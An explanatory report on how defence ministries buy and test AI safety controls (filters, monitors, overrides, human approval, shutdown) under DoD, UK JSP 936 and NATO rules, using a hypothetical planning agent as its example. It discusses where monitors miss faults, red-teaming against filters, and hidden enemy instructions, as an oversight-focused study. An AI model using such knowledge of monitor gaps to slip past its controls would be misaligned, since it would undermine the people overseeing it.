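# Testing AI Safety Controls in Defence Acquisition

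## AI controls and how defence buys and tests them

An AI safety control is anything that a developer or user adds to or around an AI system to prevent, detect, limit or stop unwanted behaviour. Defence ministries buy these controls together with the AI systems, and somebody has to decide whether the controls work before a system goes into service. Testing produces the evidence for that decision. Most of the public rules and records on the subject come from the US Department of Defense (DoD), which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

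An army headquarters might buy a planning agent built on a large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to generate text. The agent reads supply reports and unit positions, drafts plans for moving fuel and ammunition, and uses other software to book trucks and send orders. It comes with four controls. A filter scans all the text the agent produces and blocks any that breaks a rule, such as an order sending a convoy across a closed border. A monitor tracks the agent's actions, such as opening files and running tools, and raises an alarm when one falls outside the agent's permissions. An officer approves or rejects each plan before any order goes out. A shutdown command stops the agent.

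The example is invented but realistic. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reports 378 AI use cases across DoD as of February 2026. The cases the auditors examined included agentic AI.

The filter is a guardrail, meaning a control that blocks or changes a model's inputs or outputs. If the developer has trained the model to decline certain requests, those refusals are also a guardrail, although a tester cannot separate them from the model to examine them. A monitor, in the general sense, is a control that watches a system's behaviour and raises an alarm or triggers a response.

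Each of the four is also a control layer, one control among several that work together. The layers are meant to catch each other's misses, and how well they do so depends on whether they fail on the same occasions. If the filter and the monitor each miss one dangerous plan in ten, independently of each other, only one in a hundred gets past both. If both rely on the same language model and fail on the same odd phrasing, as many as one in ten could get past both. A buyer who has only the two separate scores cannot tell which case applies.

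### Testing the system and testing the control

A system test checks whether the agent does its job, for example whether its plans are feasible and arrive in time. A control test checks what happens when something has already gone wrong, such as when the agent has drafted an unlawful order or an enemy has hidden instructions in a document that it reads.

Ordinary trials contain few dangerous plans for the monitor to catch. If one in a thousand of the agent's plans is dangerous, a trial of 200 plans has about an 82 per cent chance of containing none (0.999 to the power of 200), and its result would then be the same with the monitor on or off. Even a trial of 3,000 plans would contain only about three dangerous ones, and a monitor that catches just half of all dangerous plans would have a one in eight chance of catching all three.

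So the tester has to cause failures deliberately. She can feed the system dangerous plans written by hand, or use red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system or the control fail. This gives her enough harmful events to estimate the detection rate, the share of them that the control catches. If the monitor catches all of 60 planted faults, she can be fairly confident that its detection rate is above 95 per cent, since a monitor at exactly 95 per cent would catch all 60 less than one time in twenty. But that holds only for faults like the ones she planted. If the agent's real mistakes look different, statistical analysis of these results can't correct the estimate.

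Ordinary trials are still useful for measuring the false alarm rate, the share of harmless events that a control wrongly flags, because nearly every plan in them is harmless. A filter that blocks everything has a perfect detection rate but makes the agent useless, so the buyer needs both rates, measured on the same version of the control.

Each control needs a planted failure that suits it. The filter can be tested with a forbidden text, and the monitor with an agent that takes forbidden actions on cue. The approving officer is harder to test, because an officer who expects a trick will read more carefully than usual, so the flawed plan should arrive in the middle of a long run of sound ones. For the shutdown command, the difficult case is probably an agent halfway through sending a batch of orders over a poor radio link. The tester should check what the agent had already started as well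 as whether it stopped.

### Test, evaluation, verification and validation

Defence testers produce and judge evidence about a system through test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). The planning agent's monitor can illustrate all four.

- **Test** means running the thing and recording what happens. Engineers script 60 forbidden actions and log which ones set off the alarm, and how fast.
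- **Evaluation** means judging what the record is worth for the decision at hand. The monitor caught 57 of the 60, and analysts notice that all three misses involved the same database, the one that holds unit positions.
- **Verification** is a check against the specification. The contract calls for an alarm within two seconds, and the log shows whether the monitor managed it.
- **Validation** is a check against the intended use. If the agent can send an order in half a second, a two-second alarm meets the contract and leaves the headquarters no safer.

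Official usage is narrower in places. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024), the main rulebook for operational testing, formally defines verification and validation only for models and simulations.

Testing also comes in two stages. Developmental testing finds and fixes faults during design, often with the supplier's engineers present. Operational testing tries the system with typical users in realistic conditions. The Department of Defense instruction calls for "realistic combat conditions" and a system representative of what units will receive, and it excludes the contractor's staff except in roles they would also fill in a real deployment. Planted faults are best suited to the developmental stage of testing a control, because engineers can repeat them hundreds of times. Only operational testing can show whether a tired officer on night duty still notices a bad plan.

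Neither stage guarantees a control test. Under the instruction, operational and live-fire testers judge a system's effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality. Effectiveness means whether a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions. Safety is one of fifteen considerations under suitability, alongside transportability and documentation. Testers must attack the system as an enemy would and assess its safety hazards, which covers part of what a control test would. But a test team could score all four qualities without ever making the agent misbehave to see how the monitor responds.

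A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), deals specifically with AI and adds further safety measures. (The instruction cites it under a different number, 5000.97.) The manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward, until test procedures for them mature. A planning agent built around a language model, which a headquarters might now want to buy, is generative AI, so it falls under the general instruction but not the detailed manual.

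### From requirement to update

Since 2020 DoD has bought its systems through six pathways, each with its own paperwork and pace. It would most likely buy the planning agent through the Software Acquisition Pathway, which is for programs that deliver a capability mainly through custom software. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) followed a hypothetical AI program through this pathway's planning phase and compared it with a conventional software program to see where the rules gave a program office guidance it could act on.

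The sequence starts when the headquarters, or the command above it, states what it needs in a requirement, which its service's requirements authority approves. Needs that several services share go through a joint process, which DoD replaced on 15 January 2026, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log*. Test specialists join early, through a working group that the program manager (the official accountable for cost, schedule and performance) sets up under Instruction 5000.98. The group's testers, users, safety officers and technical experts check that each requirement is measurable and testable. "The agent shall be safe" is too vague to pass, but "The monitor shall raise an alarm within two seconds for 95 per cent of forbidden actions" would pass. If the requirement does not mention the monitor, nobody later in the process has a standard to judge it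 by.

The program manager then draws up an acquisition strategy, the milestone decision authority (the senior official who lets a program move from one phase to the next) approves it, and a contracting officer signs the contract. The working group is responsible for writing into the contract the access that testers will need, including the supplier's data and tools and, for AI, the algorithms and models. If the supplier will not let testers switch the filter off, the testers cannot tell whether the filter blocked a bad order or the model did not write it. Lugo and Davis found that rules on the origin of data, on managing a model over its lifetime and on human oversight are in supplementary documents, not in the ones a program office has to produce, so each office has to interpret them for itself.

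The Pentagon's own test officials may review the test plan. They keep a list of programs under oversight, chosen for cost, political or departmental interest, or importance in combat. According to the Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) and the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, or someone they designate, approve the overall test plan for each listed program. For all other programs, the service approves its own plan. Operational testing of a listed program cannot begin until DOT&E has accepted the plan as adequate, so DOT&E can send back a plan that ignores the controls. *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026) reports a GAO finding that DOT&E's list held only 15 of roughly 110 active programs on another fast route, the middle tier of acquisition,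 in February 2026. A planning tool for one headquarters could easily be left off the list.

The service's operational test agency does the testing and reports to the head of the service, not to the program manager. On the software pathway, it may run a full initial operational test or a lighter assessment, depending on how critical the release is to the mission. If the program is on the DOT&E oversight list, DOT&E staff analyse the data separately. DOT&E reports to the Secretary of Defense, the decision authority and Congress.

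However, the milestone decision authority decides whether to field the system, and the testers only advise. Even the largest programs, which cannot enter full production until DOT&E delivers its report, can proceed if the findings are unfavourable. An official could read that the monitor missed a third of the planted faults and field the agent anyway. In wartime that might be the right decision, provided the official knew about the misses.

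Updates come next, and they are perhaps the weakest point in the sequence for AI. A program on the software pathway must deliver a first usable version within a year of committing its funds, and new capabilities at least once a year after that. If the supplier swaps in a newer language model but leaves the filter unchanged, the filter's existing test results only show how it handled the old model's mistakes. Lugo and Davis judged the pathway's direction on retraining and on performance drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change) to be weak or absent. That may be slightly harsh, because their table of governing documents includes DoD's 2020 test instruction but not Instruction 5000.98. The latter requires the program manager and the test agency to agree what will trigger a new evaluation, such as the passage of time or a change of mission. However, it leaves the thresholds to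 them, and neither of its two examples of a trigger is a change of model.

### Who sets the rules

| Policy area | Office | Answers to |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy and guidance | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), now the Super Intelligence Office | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
| Developmental testing | Developmental Test, Evaluation, and Assessments | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering |
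| Operational testing | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | Secretary of Defense |

DoD announced a new name for the CDAO on 13 November 2026 and said that existing programs and solicitations would continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change followed President Trump's September order that federal agencies say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new terminology does not change existing AI regulations. "CDAO" remains the clearer label because the directives use it.

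Outsiders cannot easily tell whether DoD also reorganised the office that autumn. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website had cut its list of leaders to two people, and Pentagon spokespersons did not give her an updated account of its structure. That leaves some doubt about the status of the Responsible AI Division, which GAO had described a month earlier as the part of the CDAO responsible for building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported that the office created to oversee responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026.

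The last restructuring on the public record came on 14 August 2025, when the Deputy Secretary of Defense moved the office under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering (CDAO, 2025). Until then, the office had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary. The move put AI policy and developmental test policy under one official. The developmental test office publishes its advice on AI in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), but its binding rules remain in the 2020 test instruction. Instruction 5000.98 took over only the operational and live-fire parts of that instruction.

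DOT&E is the only one of the three offices outside that chain of command, so its independence matters a good deal, but its findings have become harder to see. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported in August that the office had removed all its public reports from its website and that two members of Congress had written to the Defense Secretary to object.

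## What principles and directives require of a control

A rule can require a buyer to have a control, or to show that the control works. A supplier could add a shutdown command to the planning agent in an afternoon, but showing that it works would take a long series of trials. DoD, the UK Ministry of Defence and NATO have all published texts that call for controls on AI. The extent to which they also call for proof varies between texts, and sometimes between paragraphs of the same text.

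### The DoD principles and the plans that followed

The US Department of Defense (DoD) adopted five AI Ethical Principles in February 2020. The Deputy Secretary's memorandum *Implementing Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Department of Defense* (2021) reaffirmed them and applies them to AI "of any scale", for office work as well as fighting. The "responsible" principle requires DoD staff to use appropriate judgement and care and to remain answerable for the AI they deploy. "Equitable" commits the department to reducing unintended bias, and "traceable" commits it to using methods and data that its own staff can understand and audit. The other two, "reliable" and "governable", bear directly on controls.

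DoD's governable principle requires an AI capability to be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. DoD must also have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". In the planning agent, the monitor would detect unintended consequences, the filter would help avoid them, and the shutdown command would deactivate the system. But the principle sets no detection rate or time limit, so a monitor that detects one bad action in five and a shutdown that takes ten minutes would both satisfy the wording. It also doesn't specify whether a person or a program deactivates the system. When the Pentagon announced the principles, The Washington Times (2020) reported a blanket policy that a human monitor could override the AI "at all times", which is more than DoD had promised.

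The word "unintended" narrows the principle further. The principle applies if the agent sends a convoy across a closed border by mistake, but if an officer asks for that plan and the agent supplies it, the agent has arguably behaved as intended. A trained refusal or an output filter might stop the plan, but "governable" gives a buyer little basis for requiring either.

Under the "reliable" principle, each AI capability must have explicit, well-defined uses, and DoD must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. But controls often matter most when a system is operating outside its defined uses, for example when somebody asks an agent bought to plan fuel deliveries to plan a medical evacuation. A narrow reading of the principle does not require testers to try such a request, but a broader one does, because catching the agent's mistakes is the monitor's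 own defined use. The wording supports both readings, and a program office that is behind schedule will probably prefer the narrow one.

The 2021 memorandum added six tenets, which cover governance, warfighter trust, the acquisition lifecycle, requirements validation, a wider "ecosystem" of partners, and the workforce. Most concern how the department organises itself, but the warfighter trust tenet directs DoD to set up a test framework that includes real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and user feedback. Requirements validation means writing responsible AI into "all applicable AI requirements". That could matter a lot for controls, but the memorandum does not explain which requirements are applicable.

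It also ordered an implementation plan, with the final version due in 150 days, which would have been late October 2021. DoD issued the plan in 2022 as the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. According to GAO, the Pathway has 64 lines of effort, grouped by tenet and assigned to particular offices, to develop the tools, processes and resources for applying the principles at each stage of a system's life. The military services and defence agencies have to find their own staff and resources for the lines assigned to them. One of the first lines they completed was designating or hiring officials to lead the work.

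A line of effort assigns work to an office, which can complete it without adding a monitor to any particular system or producing a test record for any monitor. In January 2026 the Defense Secretary also changed the meaning of Responsible AI by tying it to models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's most exact rules on controls cover only weapons. They are set out in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), updated in March, lists no later revision. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific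 groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

Both kinds must have a way to stop. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator before carrying on. Operators must have feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off.

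The directive requires a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack or control the weapon by hand.

The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it will break off or ask for input when it should. This duty to show that a particular control works is firmer than anything in the five principles. The 2012 version said "ensure". Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted that version, calls the new wording a softer requirement in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The new wording is probably also more realistic, since no finite number of trials can ensure anything about a rare failure.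 But the directive does not quantify sufficient confidence. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It assigns the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

These test duties apply on every acquisition pathway, whether or not the Pentagon's own test officials oversee the program, so they cover weapons programs that DOT&E's short list leaves out. Testers must look for unanticipated behaviour and, where the weapon uses AI, confirm that engineers can reprogram it quickly on new data. After initial operational testing, any further change to the weapon must be tested appropriately, under DOT&E's direction, "to ensure that critical safety features have not been degraded". The directive uses the stronger verb for this requirement, and no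 other DoD text described here has such a clear rule about retesting a control after an update. However, the directive does not define a critical safety feature, so a program that never lists its own might have little to retest.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering before development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment before fielding. An approved weapon needs approval again if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

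The reviewers' checklists use different verbs for different requirements, which matters for controls. Before development, officials verify that the weapon's design lets it break off an engagement or ask the operator for input, and that test plans exist. Before fielding, they verify that the weapon, its interface and its operators' training have been "demonstrated" to allow human judgement. Tests must also have demonstrated that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour. System safety and anti-tamper mechanisms must have been "implemented". The fielding checklist does not name the break-off function. Officials can ask for its test results, which should exist, but the checklist does not require them to.

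Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews but must still be tested. They include semi-autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force (such as jamming) against equipment, and certain operator-supervised defensive weapons that fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles. The 2012 version required people to be at the same location as a supervised weapon of this kind, which, as Scharre points out, meant they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version dropped that requirement, so the only way to shut down a supervised weapon that no senior official has to review may now be over a network.

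The Deputy Secretary can also waive the reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 version required the reviewing officials to request a waiver together. The 2023 version replaced an "and" with an "or", and Scharre concludes that any one of them can now request it. He calls the waiver an escape clause from the whole approval process. However, it covers only the senior reviews, so the duties to test the weapon and review its legality remain. But a waiver removes the officials who would have checked that the testing happened. The Congressional Research Service reports that the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires DoD to notify Congress of any waiver.

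### Three products under the directive

The directive's exclusions include unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities, mines, and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Whether the directive covers an actual product depends heavily on these exclusions.

A loitering munition is a small flying weapon that circles over an area until it has a target. If the operator steers it by hand all the way to the target, it probably counts as a manually guided munition, which the directive excludes. If the operator selects one tank on a screen and the munition homes in on it, the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs the tests but no senior review. If the operator sends it to find any tank of a certain model within a ten-kilometre square, it is autonomous and needs both reviews, because a model of tank does not count as a "specific target group". Scharre considers that definition the most significant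 clarification in the 2023 text. A munition with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes also needs both reviews.

The munition that searches for targets unsupervised must break off or request operator input. If the enemy jams its radio link, it cannot request input and must break off, so testers should jam the link near the edge of the square to see whether it does. If an operator supervises the same munition while it protects an uncrewed boat from enemy equipment, it falls under one of the defensive exemptions and does not need the senior reviews. Scharre notes that this exemption, unlike the one for crewed ships and bases, is not limited to sudden or massed attacks.

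A target-recommendation tool might scan drone video and give an officer a ranked list of likely enemy vehicles. If the tool is part of an armed vehicle's fire-control system, the vehicle is a semi-autonomous weapon, a category that includes weapons that cue and prioritise targets for an operator. If the same software runs on a laptop in a headquarters, and the officer radios the list to a gun crew, it is probably not a weapon system, and the directive does not apply. This is arguable because the directive relies on DoD's dictionary to define "weapon system". The officer could make the same mistake with either version, but only the vehicle's buyer has a clear duty to retest safety features after an update.

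Neither version would get a senior review. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt because the operator chooses the target, but the directive does not specify how long or how carefully the operator must look. In the fielding review, officials must verify that somebody has demonstrated that the weapon leaves room for human judgement. The weapons that rely most on human approval as a control are therefore exempt from the check on whether that approval is meaningful. The services must still train the operators and give them an interface they can readily understand.

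The directive does not cover an office assistant that summarises emails, and only the five principles apply to it. That is reasonable for email, but the directive does not cover the planning agent either, and a bad plan could leave a brigade without fuel.

### The UK's JSP 936

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, covers both weapons and other AI. Its scope includes logistics planning and decision-support tools, so it would apply to both the planning agent and the target-recommendation tool wherever they ran. It excludes common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, where the risk from their output is low.

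"Must" marks a compulsory action in the document and "should" a recommended one. Several of the compulsory actions concern proof:

- A team must put measures in place that bound the system's behaviour, for instance by area, time or function.
- It must set performance targets and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure.
- It must demonstrate safe behaviour when inputs fall outside the conditions the system was designed for, which DoD's "reliable" principle does not clearly cover.
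- After an update, it must test old behaviours as well as new ones.

Once a system is in service, the team must monitor its performance and, if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, withdraw it until the right level of management has reviewed it. The ministry must have as much confidence in AI it buys from a supplier as it would if it had built the system itself. A supplier that relies on third-party software, as most builders of language-model agents do, must give compelling arguments that this has not undermined confidence in the result. Where AI replaces people or older technology, the ministry may accept evidence that the new system is at least as good overall. That gives testers a baseline, such as the error rate of the staff officers who used to write the plans.

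As further evidence, the ministry recommends but does not require figures on how much of the operating conditions the tests covered, and an expert's check of any output used in an important or risky decision.

The ministry's process for deciding who approves a use of AI has a weakness. It relies on a rating of residual risk, meaning the risk that remains if the controls are in place and "working as intended". Critical and severe risks go to the Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Major risks go to a defence-wide committee or similar body, and lesser ones stay with the part of the ministry that runs the project.

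Suppose the planning agent would be a severe risk with no controls and a minor one with perfect controls. The team could rate it minor and approve it locally. If the filter misses a third of the bad orders, the real risk is higher, and the officials who should have seen the case never will. Teams must repeat the assessment when material changes suggest a different level of risk, but JSP 936 does not expressly require them to base the rating on test results for the control.

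DoD's reviewers approve one weapon at a time, but in the UK the executive board of each major defence organisation must give the Second Permanent Under Secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance every year, backed by auditable evidence. The statement covers everything the organisation runs, so it is much broader than a test report on one monitor. Each organisation must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure that its projects have proper assurance, and UK Defence Journal reported in 2025 that all of them had done so.

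The compulsory parts are somewhat flexible. A cover note describes the document as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan how to comply. Teams can also tailor the requirements if they assess and manage the extra risk. The toolkit for scoring that risk is in Part 2, which is not available to the public, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a military ethics tool made with Dstl, the ministry's science laboratory.

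### NATO's principles

NATO's 2021 AI strategy contains six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability and bias mitigation. The wording on governability is close to DoD's but weaker, because it calls for the ability to "take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation", when a system misbehaves, which makes shutdown only one example of what a user might do. Reliability again means testing within defined uses, including through NATO or national certification procedures.

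Member states committed themselves to these principles as a baseline, but NATO has little means of enforcing them. When NATO set up its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, it planned for managers of its own AI projects to assess themselves periodically against the principles. NATO's own bodies would also have to comply with a certification standard once the board issued one, while member states could choose whether to use the board's products. In November 2024, the UK Ministry of Defence described the standard as still in development. NATO planned it as a process standard, which would certify how an organisation builds AI but would not by itself establish that a given monitor catches anything.

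NATO has also committed to assessing risks or impacts before it deploys AI, but it has not named an official who must approve the result. Its revised 2024 strategy keeps the six principles and adds plans for an Alliance-wide testing network, mostly worded as things that NATO and its members "should" or "need to" do.

### Which controls the texts cover

In the table, "required" means that the text plainly calls for the control or for what it does. "Implied" means that a buyer would probably need the control to meet another duty, or that the text only recommends it. "Absent" means that a system could comply without it. An override is an automatic mechanism that stops the AI, or takes over from it, at a set limit.

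| Control | DoD principles | Directive 3000.09 | JSP 936 | NATO principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardrail | Implied | Implied | Required | Implied |
| Monitor | Required | Implied | Required | Required |
| Override | Implied | Required | Implied | Implied |
| Human approval | Absent | Required for semi-autonomous weapons, absent for autonomous ones | Implied | Absent |
| Shutdown | Required | Required | Implied | Implied |

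Some of these entries are open to dispute. JSP 936 requires measures that bound behaviour, and a filter is only one way to do that. It also requires people to take a misbehaving system out of use, but it doesn't mention a command for doing so quickly. Directive 3000.09 requires a monitoring regime before fielding, but the regime covers changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, which is not quite the same as monitoring the weapon's behaviour.

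Even where a text requires both a control and a demonstration, a test of the whole system will usually satisfy it. The directive's rules on breaking off engagements and on critical safety features come closest to requiring a test of the control itself. None of the four texts sets a detection rate, a false alarm rate or a time limit for shutdown, so a buyer who wants those figures must write them into the requirement.

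## What the testing guidance tells testers to do

The principles and directives leave most of the detail of testing to manuals, guidebooks and frameworks. Someone judging the planning agent's monitor would look there for an instruction to test the monitor separately from the agent, a measure to record and a pass mark. DoD's public guidance tells testers to test some controls separately, but mostly leaves the measure and the pass mark to each program.

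### Binding rules and advice

DoD's directives, instructions and manuals are binding, while its guidebooks and frameworks are advisory. Operational testers must follow Instruction 5000.98 and its companion on AI, Manual 5000.101, and developmental testers must follow the 2020 test instruction. Lugo and Davis found that the 2020 instruction supports automated, repeated software testing but is less specific about how to accept a system whose behaviour varies from run to run.

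Much of the detail on AI is in advisory documents. In 2024, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office published frameworks for testing a model, its integration into a larger system, its fit with human users and its performance in realistic missions. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems summarises these frameworks and adds advice for developmental testers. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, published in September 2025, covers military systems that act physically in the world without continuous human control. According to its scope note, it "is not a directive".

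DoD wrote the February guidebook around policy that it had not yet approved. The text relies throughout on a "forthcoming" Instruction 5000.DT, which was to define the purposes of developmental testing and the contents of a test plan. According to a footnote, related documents on matching tests to the decisions they inform were also "under development". DoD left most of its advice on testing generative AI and on the testers' role in safety engineering to later editions. The September guidebook still listed the 2020 instruction among the department's policies, so 5000.DT had probably not replaced it by then.

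Because of these gaps and exclusions, very little of the guidance applies to the planning agent. Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI, and the February guidebook largely defers covering it. The September guidebook excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", which probably includes an agent that drafts plans and books trucks.

The February guidebook describes the two senior reviews under Directive 3000.09 as mandatory for all programs with AI. This appears to be a mistake, because the directive applies only to weapons. A program office that relied on this description might expect senior officials to check the planning agent's controls, although the directive requires no such review.

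### Shutdown

Under the February guidebook, the test strategy should include ways to "characterize and assess means to disengage or deactivate systems when necessary", as part of showing that a system is governable. This makes the shutdown command a test item in its own right. But the instruction doesn't include a measure or a threshold, so one test team might time the shutdown and count the orders that went out after it, while another might only check that the command works on an idle system.

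At the readiness review, officials decide whether a system can move from developmental to operational testing. The Department of Defense guidebook tells testers that reviewers will probably ask whether people can readily detect and stop unintended behaviour. Safety authorities, who must clear the system before service members use it in a test, will probably want evidence that the actual operators can "identify and promptly stop" such behaviour. If harmful or unexplained behaviour has appeared during development, the team must describe in detail how it will prevent, detect and stop that behaviour in the operational test.

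This is the closest the guidebook comes to requiring a control test before moving forward, but it is still advice about what reviewers are likely to ask. "Promptly" could mean half a second for an agent that sends orders or a minute for one that drafts them.

### Overrides and monitors

The guidebook covers run-time assurance most thoroughly. In this approach, a simple, separately checked safety system takes over when a complex controller nears a defined limit. The guidebook describes a machine-learning model running alongside a less capable but more dependable alternative. A decision module acts as the monitor and chooses between them in real time. It might check whether the current situation was rare in the model's training, whether the model's output lies outside the range seen in training, or whether a tiny change in the input would change the output sharply.

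A version for the planning agent might use a plain scheduling program as the backup. If the agent's plan looked unreliable, the decision module would discard it and send the officer the scheduler's plan.

The Department of Defense guidebook lists what developmental testers "will need to verify" about such an arrangement:

- The monitor can reliably identify, in real time, when the model is dependable and when it is not.
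- The switch to the backup, and back again, is timely, effective and reliable.
- The backup does the job adequately in the cases where the system actually calls on it.
- The parts do not produce harmful new behaviour when they interact.
- If the backup is a person, then attention, fatigue, response time and bias do not cause problems.
- The whole arrangement works within the power and cooling available.

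Each item can fail separately. Suppose the agent drafts 10,000 plans, of which 100 are bad. The monitor catches 90 of them, and the scheduler produces a sound plan in 80 of those 90 cases. Twenty bad plans then reach the officer, twice as many as the monitor missed. If the monitor also wrongly flags 2 per cent of the 9,900 sound plans, it will trigger the weaker scheduler unnecessarily 198 times, more than twice as often as it does so correctly. A tester who recorded only how many bad plans reached the officer would not know whether to fix the monitor or the scheduler.

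The list sets out what testers should examine, but its standards are words such as "reliably", "timely" and "adequately". The guidebook also warns that run-time assurance makes testing harder in some ways, because it adds new ways to fail and makes the causes of poor performance harder to trace. The guidebook describes the designer's choice as between a hard-to-test combination of systems and a single hard-to-test system. Testers should therefore tell developers early how much work it would take to test a planned override.

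The September guidebook lists run-time assurance and adversarial testing among its methods for planning and carrying out tests. Its summary points out that removing the operator from continuous control moves responsibility for safety from the user towards the designer, developer and tester. That is a strong reason to test an override separately, since there may be nobody at the controls to compensate if it fails.

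### Where to look for failures

In standard test design, testers space test points across the expected conditions and estimate performance in between. This works for an aircraft, whose behaviour mostly changes smoothly with speed and altitude. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the method tends to overestimate how predictable machine-learning systems are, because small changes in input can cause sudden changes in output. Bad results can be scattered throughout the normal operating range, with no theory to predict where.

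The guidebook recommends different tests for average and worst-case performance. Spaced test points may be enough to measure the average. For the worst case, it recommends a search in which testers or their software use each result to choose the next input, gradually getting closer to a failure. Automated tools for this search need a simulated environment that DoD has accredited for that use.

The same approach suits a monitor that uses machine learning. A monitor that catches orders to cross a closed border when they are given at noon and at midnight may still miss one given at dusk, or one that spells the border town's name differently. Testers may also be unable to repeat a failure they find, because they can't always reproduce the exact input.

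### Setting the pass mark

The guidebook's best advice on measures comes from an unrelated example, a hypothetical chemical weapons detector. If the contract rewards the supplier only for detecting attacks, training will push the detector to raise the alarm too often, perhaps so often that troops can't use it. The supplier could instead optimise a standard score that combines detections and false alarms, but it may not weight them as a commander would.

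The Department of Defense guidebook suggests that developers train several experimental versions with different penalties for each kind of error. Plotting the results shows how many more false alarms come with each gain in detection. The point on the curve that looks like the best compromise might still be wrong for the mission. A headquarters might accept twenty needless alarms a day to stop one convoy from driving into a minefield, but it would not accept that many to catch misspelt place names.

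According to the guidebook, developers generally cannot work out acceptable error limits by themselves, and developmental testers should help set minimum levels based on the mission's needs. Because those needs vary, DoD has good reason not to publish one detection rate for every monitor. But if the requirement has no figure and nobody on the test team proposes one, the monitor may never have a pass mark.

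The CDAO frameworks take the same approach to fielded systems. Testers and users should set performance thresholds that trigger intervention, and keep measuring performance to see when drift or a change in the environment calls for retraining or more tests. The guidebook's summary of the frameworks does not suggest values for the thresholds or name an official who must act when a system crosses one.

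### Human approval and guardrails

Human approval comes under the CDAO framework on human-systems integration, which covers how well people and a system work together. The framework has thirteen topics, each with a recommended action for the test strategy. It recommends that testers evaluate whether users know the system's limits and measure users' workload in both normal and abnormal conditions. Testers should also check whether users' trust is calibrated, meaning that they rely on the system about as much as its performance justifies. Training tests should use representative service members, "not engineers, contractors, or 'golden' crews". The framework also recommends that programs submit their division of tasks between people and machine as part of an assurance case, a structured argument that links claims about a system to evidence.

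All of this is relevant to whether the approving officer will notice a bad plan, but none of the thirteen actions listed in the Department of Defense guidebook is to plant bad recommendations and count how many the officer rejects. A tester might do that to measure calibration, but could also give the officer a questionnaire about trust. The CDAO lists behavioural tests, surveys and interviews as suitable methods, and notes that several topics still need new survey scales. It found no ready-made measurements for two topics, the effect of an AI system's explanations and unexpected behaviour that emerges when people and systems interact.

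The guidance gives testers less help with guardrails, the filters and trained refusals that are the usual controls on a language model. DoD has largely left the testing of language models to later editions. The February guidebook describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy as a discipline". The CDAO's framework for testing models recommends red-teaming, which could include attempts to get past a filter. But to judge the filter separately from the model, red-teamers also need a record of what the model produced before the filter acted.

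Testers might not have access to that record. The guidebook warns that standard contract wording on "software" may not cover a machine-learning model, and wording on "data" may not cover the data used to train and test it.

### Whether the guidance reaches a program office

Lugo and Davis's scenario analysis is relevant to whether a program office would find clear direction in the testing guidance. It compares an AI targeting tool with conventional software that plans fuel-efficient flights. The AI tool combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and it runs on hardware close to the fighting, with poor communications.

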